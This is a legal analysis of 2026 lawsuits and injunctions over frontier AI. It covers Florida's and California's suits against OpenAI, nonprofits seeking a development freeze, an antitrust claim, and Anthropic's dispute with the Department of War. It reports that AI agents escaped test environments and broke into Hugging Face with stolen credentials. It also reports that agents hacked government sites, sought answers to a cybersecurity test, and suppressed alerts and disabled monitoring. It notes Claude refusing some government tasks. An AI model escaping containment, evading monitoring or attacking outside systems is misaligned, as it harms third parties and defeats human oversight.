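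Even if the judge admits all of these statements, they help the state less than they seem to. They are evidence of danger, which Florida does not have to prove separately on the consumer-protection counts. It has to prove that OpenAI probably deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. OpenAI can argue that it is not hiding the risk, because its leaders publicly warn of catastrophe. The state can reasonably answer that parents see the advertisements, not the essays, and that a company that believes its technology is dangerous should know not to sell it as safe. This answer works best for warnings about harm to ChatGPT's users, because a warning about losing control of future systems does not show that the claim "safe for teens," made to parents in 2026, was false.

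The state's motion blurs that difference by describing ChatGPT as a service that the defendants concede "poses an existential risk to the continued survival of humankind." But Christiano's warning was about where a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities might lead, and a judge would want to know why it justifies restricting the chatbot people use today. The warning is more relevant to the state's request to stop the development of new models.

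Supporting regulation is also different from agreeing to an injunction. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that developing AI safely "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and that OpenAI wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company," as Walker and Lotz report. That position is self-interested but consistent. A rule for everyone would leave OpenAI's competitive position roughly intact, whereas an order against OpenAI alone would let its rivals keep building the same kind of systems. Altman could agree to a consent order if he wanted a court to bind his company, but there is no public sign that he has offered to.

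Treating such warnings as near-consent would also discourage executives and researchers from speaking candidly about risk, since their statements could help a state shut down their work. Company lawyers would tell them to keep quiet. This doesn't justify excluding the evidence, but a judge should be slow to read a call for regulation as a concession that the company is breaking the law.

### What the incidents prove

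The motion's evidence about OpenAI's agents is more specific. It cites their break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an attack on RubyGems, a service for distributing code, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government site. According to Rohrer, Uthmeier called the Australian site a government health care system in his video. Stan identifies it more narrowly as a portal for Medicare statistics.

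Several of these accounts come from OpenAI, which makes them hard to dispute. The state also relies on an Axios report, published two days before the filing, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These included agents escaping the isolated environments meant to contain them and trying to avoid monitoring. The incidents varied in severity, and most of those examined so far had caused no known harm outside the companies, so the number is less alarming than it sounds. A judge would probably also want documents or a witness instead of a news article.

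The incidents are good evidence that OpenAI cannot reliably control its agents. They support the request about new models much better than they support the rest of the motion, because the Hugging Face break-in began during an internal test, before any customer was involved. They are awkward evidence in a consumer case for the same reason, and no one has reported that any of the named intrusions injured a Floridian who had relied on an OpenAI advertisement.

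Shortly before the motion, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards and "alignment improvements," meaning better ways to make models do what their developers intend. OpenAI can argue that an order is unnecessary because it has already stopped, and Florida can reply that an order to stay stopped would therefore place little burden on OpenAI. The main difference is that OpenAI would decide when to resume training under its own plan, while a third party would decide under Florida's proposed order.

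### From deceptive advertising to a ban on research

Florida's consumer-protection act forbids unfair or deceptive practices "in the conduct of any trade or commerce," which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing goods or services. Selling ChatGPT subscriptions clearly fits this definition, but it is not obvious that training a model in a California laboratory does when no customer can use the model yet, even if the company intends to sell it later.

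The state could answer that a court may forbid some lawful conduct to stop unlawful conduct from recurring, as the order in *E-Racer* did when it barred a call center from taking any new work. It could argue that OpenAI will market each new model with the same false assurances, so the judge should stop the models as well. But E-Racer's whole business allegedly depended on frightening people into paying, whereas a judge could forbid OpenAI's assurances and let its research continue. Similarly, the Supreme Court said in *Winter* that a judge could order the Navy to write its impact statement without stopping the sonar.

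Public nuisance is a more natural basis for a development ban because it concerns danger to the public, regardless of what customers were told. But the easier standard in *E-Racer* comes from the consumer act, so Uthmeier might have to prove irreparable harm on the nuisance count. Also, the nuisance he alleged in June was the release of ChatGPT in Florida without proper safeguards, not the development of its successor.

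The complaint creates a similar problem for the whole request because it asks the court to stop OpenAI from continuing its practices "in the State of Florida." A temporary injunction normally protects the plaintiff's chance of winning what the complaint asks for, and a judge may doubt that this wording covers model training outside Florida. Uthmeier could amend the complaint, but that would give OpenAI a new claim to challenge before the court issued any order.

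### Whether a Florida judge can stop work in California

All five OpenAI companies have their principal offices in San Francisco, and Altman lives in California. Florida bases its case for jurisdiction over them on ChatGPT's millions of users in the state, including thousands in Highlands County. Those users are probably enough for claims about advertising to Floridians or collecting their children's data. The US Supreme Court held in *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017) that when a company is based elsewhere, a state court needs a link between the particular claim and what the company did in the state. That link is weaker for a claim about a future model that nobody in Florida has used.

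A court that has power over a defendant can issue an injunction ordering it to act, or stop acting, outside the court's territory. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952), the Supreme Court let a federal court in Texas restrain an American who was putting the Bulova name on watches in Mexico City. But Congress has wider power over conduct abroad than Florida has over conduct in California. The Constitution limits how far one state may control business in another, and OpenAI would argue that California, where it does its research, has the better claim to regulate it.

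A ban on *offering* unapproved new models in Florida would avoid most of this trouble. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. Florida could similarly argue that it is setting conditions for sales in the state. OpenAI could then get approval, keep offering Floridians the older model, or withdraw from the state. Scribner notes that OpenAI could use location-based restrictions to treat Florida differently.

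Such an order might still influence development nationally, because OpenAI would probably prefer one approved model to two versions. But it would not address the danger that Florida's best evidence concerns, because an agent that escapes during a test in California can attack a computer in Florida even if OpenAI never offers it to customers there. A Florida court could defend this order most easily, but may lack the power to make one that would reduce the risk of such an attack.

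### Who would approve the guardrails

The published accounts of the motion do not identify the third party. The judge could appoint an expert, let the two sides choose a private testing organization, or accept a government body's approval, though a state judge could not compel a federal agency to do the work. Whoever took the job would need access to unreleased models and some protection from being sued for approving a model that later caused harm.

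The choice matters because the third party would hold most of the power. StreamCast's court-appointed expert only had to help choose a filter for listed songs. An expert in the Florida case would have to decide how safe a new AI model must be, a question on which AI developers disagree. If the order set no standard, the expert's opinion would bind OpenAI, and the company could fairly object that the judge had delegated a decision that belongs to a court or a legislature.

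*E-Racer* offers Uthmeier some support on this point, because the appeals court accepted an order with an unnamed monitor. But the company in that case already knew what conduct was forbidden, and the monitor only watched for violations. Under Florida's motion, OpenAI could not know whether training a model was forbidden until the third party approved or rejected it.

A court could issue a more specific order requiring OpenAI to let a named evaluator test each model above a computing threshold, run agents only in environments that the evaluator has tried to break out of, and publish the results before release. That would leave the final decision with OpenAI and give Uthmeier much less than he wants, but a judge could tell whether the company had obeyed.

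### The preemption defense

Federal law displaces state law when the two conflict, a rule called preemption. Under a rare rule called complete preemption, a federal statute takes over a subject so thoroughly that even state-law claims count as federal. The federal judge held in September that complete preemption did not apply, but OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption as a defense in Highlands County.

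Federal preemption is most relevant to the children's data request, because COPPA bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with its rules. The Ninth Circuit held in *Jones v. Google* that this does not block state-law claims over conduct that COPPA also forbids. A Florida judge does not have to follow that decision, but it supports an order requiring parental consent for children under 13. A ban on collecting any data from 16-year-olds would be easier to challenge.

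Congress has passed no general statute on developing AI models, so OpenAI would have trouble finding a federal law that conflicts with the request to stop development. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot by itself displace a state statute, and Florida is suing under a consumer law that applies to every business. The limits on Florida's power over work in other states look like a better defense to this request than federal preemption.

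### No decision by early December

The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026, more than two months after Uthmeier filed it. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as "under deliberation" and records no later event. No public record shows a hearing or a written opposition from OpenAI, though the court's own file may contain either.

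The judge can decide the six requests separately. An order on children's data and specific advertising claims would fit the consumer act, but the request about new models is the least likely to succeed in its present form. Florida's rules let a judge excuse the state from posting a bond. OpenAI could appeal any injunction immediately to Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal, which opened in 2023. That court does not have to follow the Fourth District's decision in *E-Racer*, so OpenAI could ask it to require the state to prove irreparable harm.

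## The California suits to stop or change frontier AI development

In November 2026, four nonprofits and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed separate suits over AI development in San Francisco Superior Court, four days apart. The nonprofits want an order that would stop five leading developers from building anything more capable than what they already have. Bonta sued only OpenAI, over the way it tests its models. Both suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Neither faces much of the difficulty Florida has with work done in another state, because OpenAI and most of the other developers have their headquarters in California.

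### The freeze the nonprofits want

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits (the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on 12 November. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own more capable successors;
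- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches people at most intellectual tasks) or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the nonprofits seek an order barring the five companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their most advanced ones as of 12 November 2026. The order would also bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research aimed at more capable AI.

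The fixed date makes this request clearer than Florida's, under which OpenAI would have to wait for an unnamed third party to approve its guardrails. But the court would still have to define "more capable." A new model may be better at chemistry and worse at writing, and a developer can improve an old model's results by giving it better tools. The judge could set maximum scores on named tests, but the companies could then improve their models in ways those tests do not measure. The second part would also be hard to define. Engineers already use AI agents for much of their work, so the court would have to specify when an agent is directing research and when it is only helping.

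There is no public sign that the nonprofits have asked for a preliminary injunction. Without one, the companies can keep developing models until the nonprofits win the case, which could take years. If a judge granted the order in 2029, its fixed date would require the companies to withdraw every better model they had released since November 2026, and customers would by then depend on those models.

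The nonprofits may have good reasons to wait. Private plaintiffs do not get California's presumption of public harm, and the judge would probably require a bond. But a long wait would make it harder to argue later that the danger was too urgent to leave until trial.

### What the companies' warnings can prove

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on statements by the companies and their leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has spoken of "civilization destruction."

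In the papers it filed to sell its shares, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. This statement is less dramatic than the others but may be the most useful to the nonprofits. In the StreamCast case, Judge Wilson found irreparable harm partly because StreamCast could never pay what it would owe, and the nonprofits could make the same argument here. That would show that money could not make up for a catastrophe, but not that one is likely before trial. Amodei's 25% doesn't show that either, because it isn't limited to that period.

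The complaint also describes harm that has already happened. It cites the Australian intrusion, which also appears in Florida's motion, and says that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote count data. News reports cited in the complaint attribute the false report and the paywall bypass to Anthropic's models. These incidents are good evidence that developers do not fully control their agents. But better containment might have prevented them, so they do not show that a court needs to freeze development.

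Hetzscholdt makes the related criticism that the complaint tends to treat incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it, though he thinks the evidence of control problems is substantial. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings they only partly understand, because trials and monitoring keep the risks acceptable. The nonprofits can answer that AI developers have no comparably reliable trials.

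### Whether the nonprofits have lost money or property

Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) on the public's behalf. That year voters passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to plaintiffs who have "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. An organization that sues because it fears human extinction may not meet this requirement.

The California Supreme Court made this easier for organizations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association represents doctors and objected to the health insurer Aetna's policy on referring patients to doctors outside its network. The association's staff spent more than 200 hours investigating the policy and advising members. The court held that this diverted staff time could count as lost money or property. To qualify, an organization must have spent its resources to serve a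 mission it already had, in response to a practice that threatened that mission. The cost of preparing or running a lawsuit does not count.

The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Public Citizen, which also campaigns on drug prices and banking, could probably show what it put aside. The Alliance for Secure AI may find this harder, because responding to dangerous AI is its ordinary work. One qualified plaintiff would probably be enough for the case to continue.

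In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organization cannot gain the right to sue in federal court by spending money to oppose what the defendant does. The nonprofits are therefore much better off in state court.

### Which law the companies are breaking

The UCL bans "unlawful" practices, so a plaintiff who shows that a practice breaks some other law can get an injunction under the UCL. For hacking, the obvious candidates are the federal and California computer-crime laws that Amazon used against Perplexity. In that case, the Ninth Circuit decided that the Assistant was a tool and that the customer was the one entering Amazon's computers. When a developer runs an agent in its own tests, there is no customer, so the developer looks like the one using the tool. But the federal law requires intentional access and the California law requires knowing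 access, and a developer can argue that it did not know which computers its agents had entered.

No statute forbids building artificial general intelligence, so the nonprofits rely on public nuisance law. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they cite past incidents and potential future harm. California's Civil Code normally lets a private party sue over a public nuisance only if it suffered a special injury. The nonprofits may hope to avoid that rule by suing under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), and the companies will presumably call this an evasion.

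The UCL also bans "unfair" practices, even if they break no other law. California's appeals courts disagree about how to identify an unfair practice when the plaintiff is not a competitor. Some weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, so the parties at trial would have to argue about the value of AI. Others require a link to a policy that the legislature has adopted. The nonprofits could cite California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. The companies would reply that the legislature considered the risk and chose disclosure over a ban.

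### When a court may decline to decide

Even if the nonprofits prove a violation, a California judge may refuse a UCL injunction that would require the court to set complex policy or do a regulator's job. Lawyers call this abstention. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeals court declined to judge how a health insurer paid for care, because that would have meant deciding how the managed-care industry should work. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), another appeals court declined to enforce the minimum nursing hours that a statute set for care homes, and left enforcement to the state health department.

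But judges do not always abstain when a subject is difficult. In *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), an appeals court let a UCL case over autism treatment go ahead because interpreting a statute is ordinary work for a court.

The freeze looks more like *Desert Healthcare*. No statute sets how capable a model may be, so the judge would have to weigh the danger of new models against their benefits to medicine, the economy and national defense. The nonprofits' best answer is that judges usually abstain when an agency can deal with the problem, and no California agency licenses AI models. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, notes that Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI bill even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it. Some judges would see that as a reason to step in, but more would probably conclude that the decision belongs to Congress.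 Abstention seems a more serious threat to this suit than the rule about lost money or property.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Bonta's suit concerns an incident that OpenAI has largely admitted. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The agents were meant to stay in an isolated environment, but they found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw.

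About 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a 26 August report that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one, as summarized in Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026).

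The damage was limited. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents had accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A court may be more troubled that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

### What Bonta alleges and asks for

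California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. The suit appears to be the first by a US state specifically over the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

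Bonta also alleges deception. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but Bonta says it had not set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for. He adds that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Radar Digital points out that the larger figure does not necessarily mean 80 successful attacks on outsiders, and some incidents may have been minor. Bonta says he cannot tell how serious they were because OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers can ask the judge to order OpenAI to produce the records.

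Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices and end the nuisance. He also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted eighty incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, they would owe $88 million. Even the larger penalty would probably matter less to OpenAI than an order controlling how it tests its models.

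OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to target it alone for a problem that all the major developers have recognized (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The incidents involving Anthropic's models support this claim, but a company cannot normally excuse a violation by showing that others do the same. OpenAI also says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. This is more useful in court because it lets OpenAI argue that an injunction is no longer necessary.

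Bonta can answer that OpenAI's voluntary measures may not last. He says in his complaint that the training pause OpenAI announced on 25 September ended on 1 October, three days after Florida filed its motion. OpenAI had said it would not resume until it had additional safeguards. It may say that it had them by then, but a judge would want to see what they were. Bonta also cites OpenAI's early October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

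### How a court ends a public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant created or helped create the hazard. A judge can then order abatement, which means removing the hazard. The defendant may have to change its conduct, do the repairs or pay into a fund for them. Abatement does not compensate people for past injuries.

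The leading California precedent for a broad order is *People v. ConAgra* (2017). Ten cities and counties sued paint manufacturers that had decades earlier promoted lead paint for use inside homes, despite knowing it could poison children. The trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to inspect homes and remove the hazard. The appeals court upheld their liability but limited the fund to homes built before 1951, because the evidence did not show that the companies had promoted the paint for interiors after that. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the suit began.

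*ConAgra* helps Bonta because it holds companies responsible for a hazard they knowingly created, even if their products were legal at the time. But the lead paint in that case was already on the walls of people's homes, while the danger from OpenAI's next test has not yet materialized. A court asked to prevent a future nuisance normally wants strong evidence that it will occur. More than 80 losses of control would be good evidence if enough of them threatened people outside the company.

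The Oklahoma Supreme Court took a much narrower view of nuisance in 2021, when it overturned a $465 million judgment against the drugmaker Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids. It held that Oklahoma's nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products. The court reasoned that a manufacturer no longer controls a product after selling it, and could face liability forever if nuisance law applied. It also said that judges should leave such policy problems to the legislature. California courts do not have to follow the ruling, but OpenAI will surely cite it.

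The Oklahoma ruling's reasoning about control does not fit the Hugging Face attack well. OpenAI was running the agents itself and had not sold them, so the case is closer to a factory that lets fumes escape than to a drug company whose pills end up in the wrong hands. OpenAI's better argument is that the agents injured one private company, and a public nuisance must interfere with a right the public shares. Bonta would reply that the same agents could have reached any computer connected to the internet. The nonprofits would have more trouble with the Oklahoma ruling, because much of their complaint concerns products the companies lawfully offer to customers.

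### What each side would have to prove

| Question | Nonprofits | Attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | They lost money, property or staff time because of the companies' practices | Nothing further, because the UCL authorizes him to sue |
| Violation | Developing and deploying more capable AI is unlawful or unfair | OpenAI misled people about its testing, or the testing is a public nuisance |
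| Harm, if they seek a preliminary injunction | Their harm without the order would outweigh the companies' harm with it | A reasonable probability of winning, after which the court presumes harm to the public |
| Fit of the order | Nothing short of a freeze would be enough | Particular changes to testing would reduce the danger |

Bonta has the easier case on every row. He could also ask for measures that OpenAI has already said it takes, such as continuous monitoring and secure test environments. OpenAI could hardly argue that keeping its own promises would cause it grave harm, which is what it would have to show to rebut the presumption under *IT Corp.*

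He would still have to turn a general demand for safety into specific terms that a judge can enforce by contempt. An order could, for example, forbid cyberattack tests on any network with a path to the internet, require staff to watch the agents throughout the tests, and require OpenAI to report any escape to the state within 24 hours. This would not satisfy the nonprofits, because OpenAI could keep building more capable models.

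Other states have asked for something in between. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's alleged encouragement of self-harm and violence. According to Claims Journal, they also want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for such alignment, so OpenAI could object that the condition is too vague or amounts to a permanent ban.

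### A suit against slowing down

Some of the same companies face a lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to do part of what the nonprofits want. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier," according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The users claim the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

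The plaintiffs would first have to prove an agreement. Several chief executives can each say that slowing down would be wise without promising one another anything. If the companies did agree, their good intentions might not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

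Both groups of plaintiffs could win without the rulings conflicting. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a freeze that a judge imposed after a trial would not be an agreement. It would also bind all five developers equally, so none of them would have to trust the others to slow down. A consent order that several developers negotiated together would carry more antitrust risk, because they would be agreeing on how fast to compete.

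### The cases in early December

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of either California suit or the antitrust claim, and there is no public sign that Bonta has asked for a preliminary injunction. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that he repeated in his 22 November newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags."

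Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond. Their usual first move is a demurrer, which argues that the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if every alleged fact were true. The nonprofits' suit is especially vulnerable to a demurrer because its main weaknesses are legal. Bonta's claim that OpenAI deceived the public depends much more on the facts, so it has a better chance of reaching the stage where OpenAI must hand over its records.

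## Anthropic v. Department of War: an injunction that lifted a restriction

AI companies can also seek injunctions. In March 2026, Anthropic, one of the five developers that the California nonprofits want to freeze, obtained one against the Department of War and other federal agencies, which had moved to cut it off from government work. Six months later, a second court let the Department exclude the company under a different statute.

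### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms had always forbidden two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI selects and attacks targets by itself. In the fall of 2025 the Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal decisions reliably and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

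On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Department of War and similar agencies would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. The government had never applied the label to an American company before.

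On 4 March Anthropic received two letters that formalized the designation, each under a different statute. One of these, section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, sends legal challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to fight in two places:

| Date in 2026 | San Francisco: both announcements and the section 3252 letter | Washington: the section 4713 letter |
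|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues and requests an injunction | Anthropic asks for review |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin grants a preliminary injunction but delays it for seven days | – |
| 8 April | – | The court refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims | – |
| 25 September | – | The court upholds the designation, 2 to 1 |
| 13 October | – | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

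### Seventeen days to an injunction

Anthropic had asked for a temporary restraining order, but the day after it sued, Lin decided to go directly to a preliminary injunction so that the government would have time to respond and she would have evidence to work with. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the government filed its opposition on 17 March, Anthropic replied on 20 March, and Lin heard argument on 24 March.

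The hearing damaged the government's case. Its lawyer conceded that Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all." When asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer answered, "I don't know." Yet the government would not rule out enforcing the ban. Anthropic had evidence of immediate harm, including delayed deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars and worried inquiries from more than a hundred business customers.

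Lin found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company a fair hearing and misused section 3252. She stressed that the Department could stop using Claude whenever it liked, but in her view it had broken the law by going much further.

### An order that someone can check

The Northern District of California's three-page *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) bars the defendant agencies, as defined in Judge Lin's accompanying opinion, from carrying out Trump's directive of 27 February. It also bars the Department of War and Hegseth from carrying out Hegseth's directive of the same day or the section 3252 designation of 3 March. The government had to report on its compliance by 6 April.

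This wording is easy to apply because each forbidden act is tied to a document with an author and a date. Officials can tell which instructions to ignore, and Anthropic could prove a violation by producing a memo that relied on one of them. Lin also wrote that the order did not require the Department to buy Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers.

A plaintiff suing an AI developer can seldom point to a dated directive for the judge to block. The nearest equivalent is probably a named model, feature or test. Florida's request about "new models" doesn't identify any of these.

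The order is less precise where it bans "any other action" to further the purposes of the directives. Breaking Defense quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who said some lawyers thought the injunction did not cover the section 4713 designation, though it could also be read as blocking enforcement of that designation. Hegseth had ordered the Department to designate Anthropic without naming a statute, so both letters arguably carried out his directive. But Congress had given review of section 4713 decisions to the D.C. Circuit alone.

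Lin set the bond at $100. Nonprofits that sue AI developers may not gain much by citing that figure. The government stood to lose little by leaving Anthropic eligible for contracts, whereas a developer ordered to stop training could lose billions.

### The August ruling

The government appealed the March injunction, and the Ninth Circuit docketed the appeal on 2 April, according to Anthropic (2026). The order remained in force, and the agencies had complied with it for five months when Lin decided the case on 27 August. She ruled without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts.

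Lin then applied the *eBay* factors to decide whether Anthropic should get a permanent injunction. The government argued that she should send the designation back to the Department without canceling it, and that she could not both cancel it and issue an injunction for the same harm. Lin thought the errors were too serious to leave the designation in place. She added that canceling it would not be enough, because agencies could still act on Trump's directive. Trump was not a defendant, so she directed the relief at the agencies that would have to carry out his directive.

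The government also said that it had stopped the conduct. Lin applied the federal rule that a defendant who stops voluntarily can still face an injunction unless it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur. The government had kept defending its actions and had refused to agree to an order, so its promise was hard to rely on. The same rule would apply to a developer in federal court that argued, as OpenAI can in Florida and California, that its own safeguards make an order unnecessary.

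In March, Lin delayed her order for a week so that the government could appeal. In August, she refused to grant another delay because the government had been under the first injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The two courts ruled differently partly because they reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed a ban covering every federal agency, including ones with no military role, and an attempt to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic even in unrelated business. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Department's decision to keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Just Security similarly distinguishes an operational judgment about which tools the military uses, which it says deserves substantial deference, from a legal sanction. But it counts a designation that pressures other companies to avoid Anthropic as a legal sanction,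 so its test does not fully support the D.C. Circuit.

The statutes also define the risk differently. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while Section 4713 concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Lin thought Section 3252 described covert attacks, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not attacking anyone. Section 4713 is easier to stretch to a supplier that makes its product refuse certain tasks.

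In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped the model from performing government tasks more than once. The Department was also unsure that Claude would work when needed because of a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation.

Lin had concentrated on a different danger, that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off after delivery. The evidence showed that it could not, because the government's copies run on systems that Anthropic cannot reach. The Department later shifted its argument to the risk of a sabotaged update, but it had tested earlier updates itself before installing them. On refusals, Lin discussed a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial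 version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody there suspected malice.

A commander has good reason to worry about a model that might refuse an order, but "manipulate" is a strange word for a limit that the supplier announces in advance, especially in a list that begins with sabotage. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

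The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the Department acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on AI regulation. Lin pointed out that the two restrictions had been in the contract all along, and that the Department saw no security risk in them until the dispute became public. The Department's memorandum complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." That phrase is strong evidence for Lin's reading, although the Department began demanding "all lawful uses" before the dispute became public.

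### How each court treated national security

Both courts accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but they applied it differently. Lin looked for evidence of a specific risk but found government conduct inconsistent with one. A day after the Department finalized the designation, the under secretary who had written the memorandum emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a new contract. Lin concluded that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics."

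The D.C. Circuit left it to Hegseth to weigh the risks. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm," Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. But it set a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Department obtains AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court's reasoning is close to that in *Winter*, and a developer whose models the military uses could cite both decisions against a request to shut those models down.

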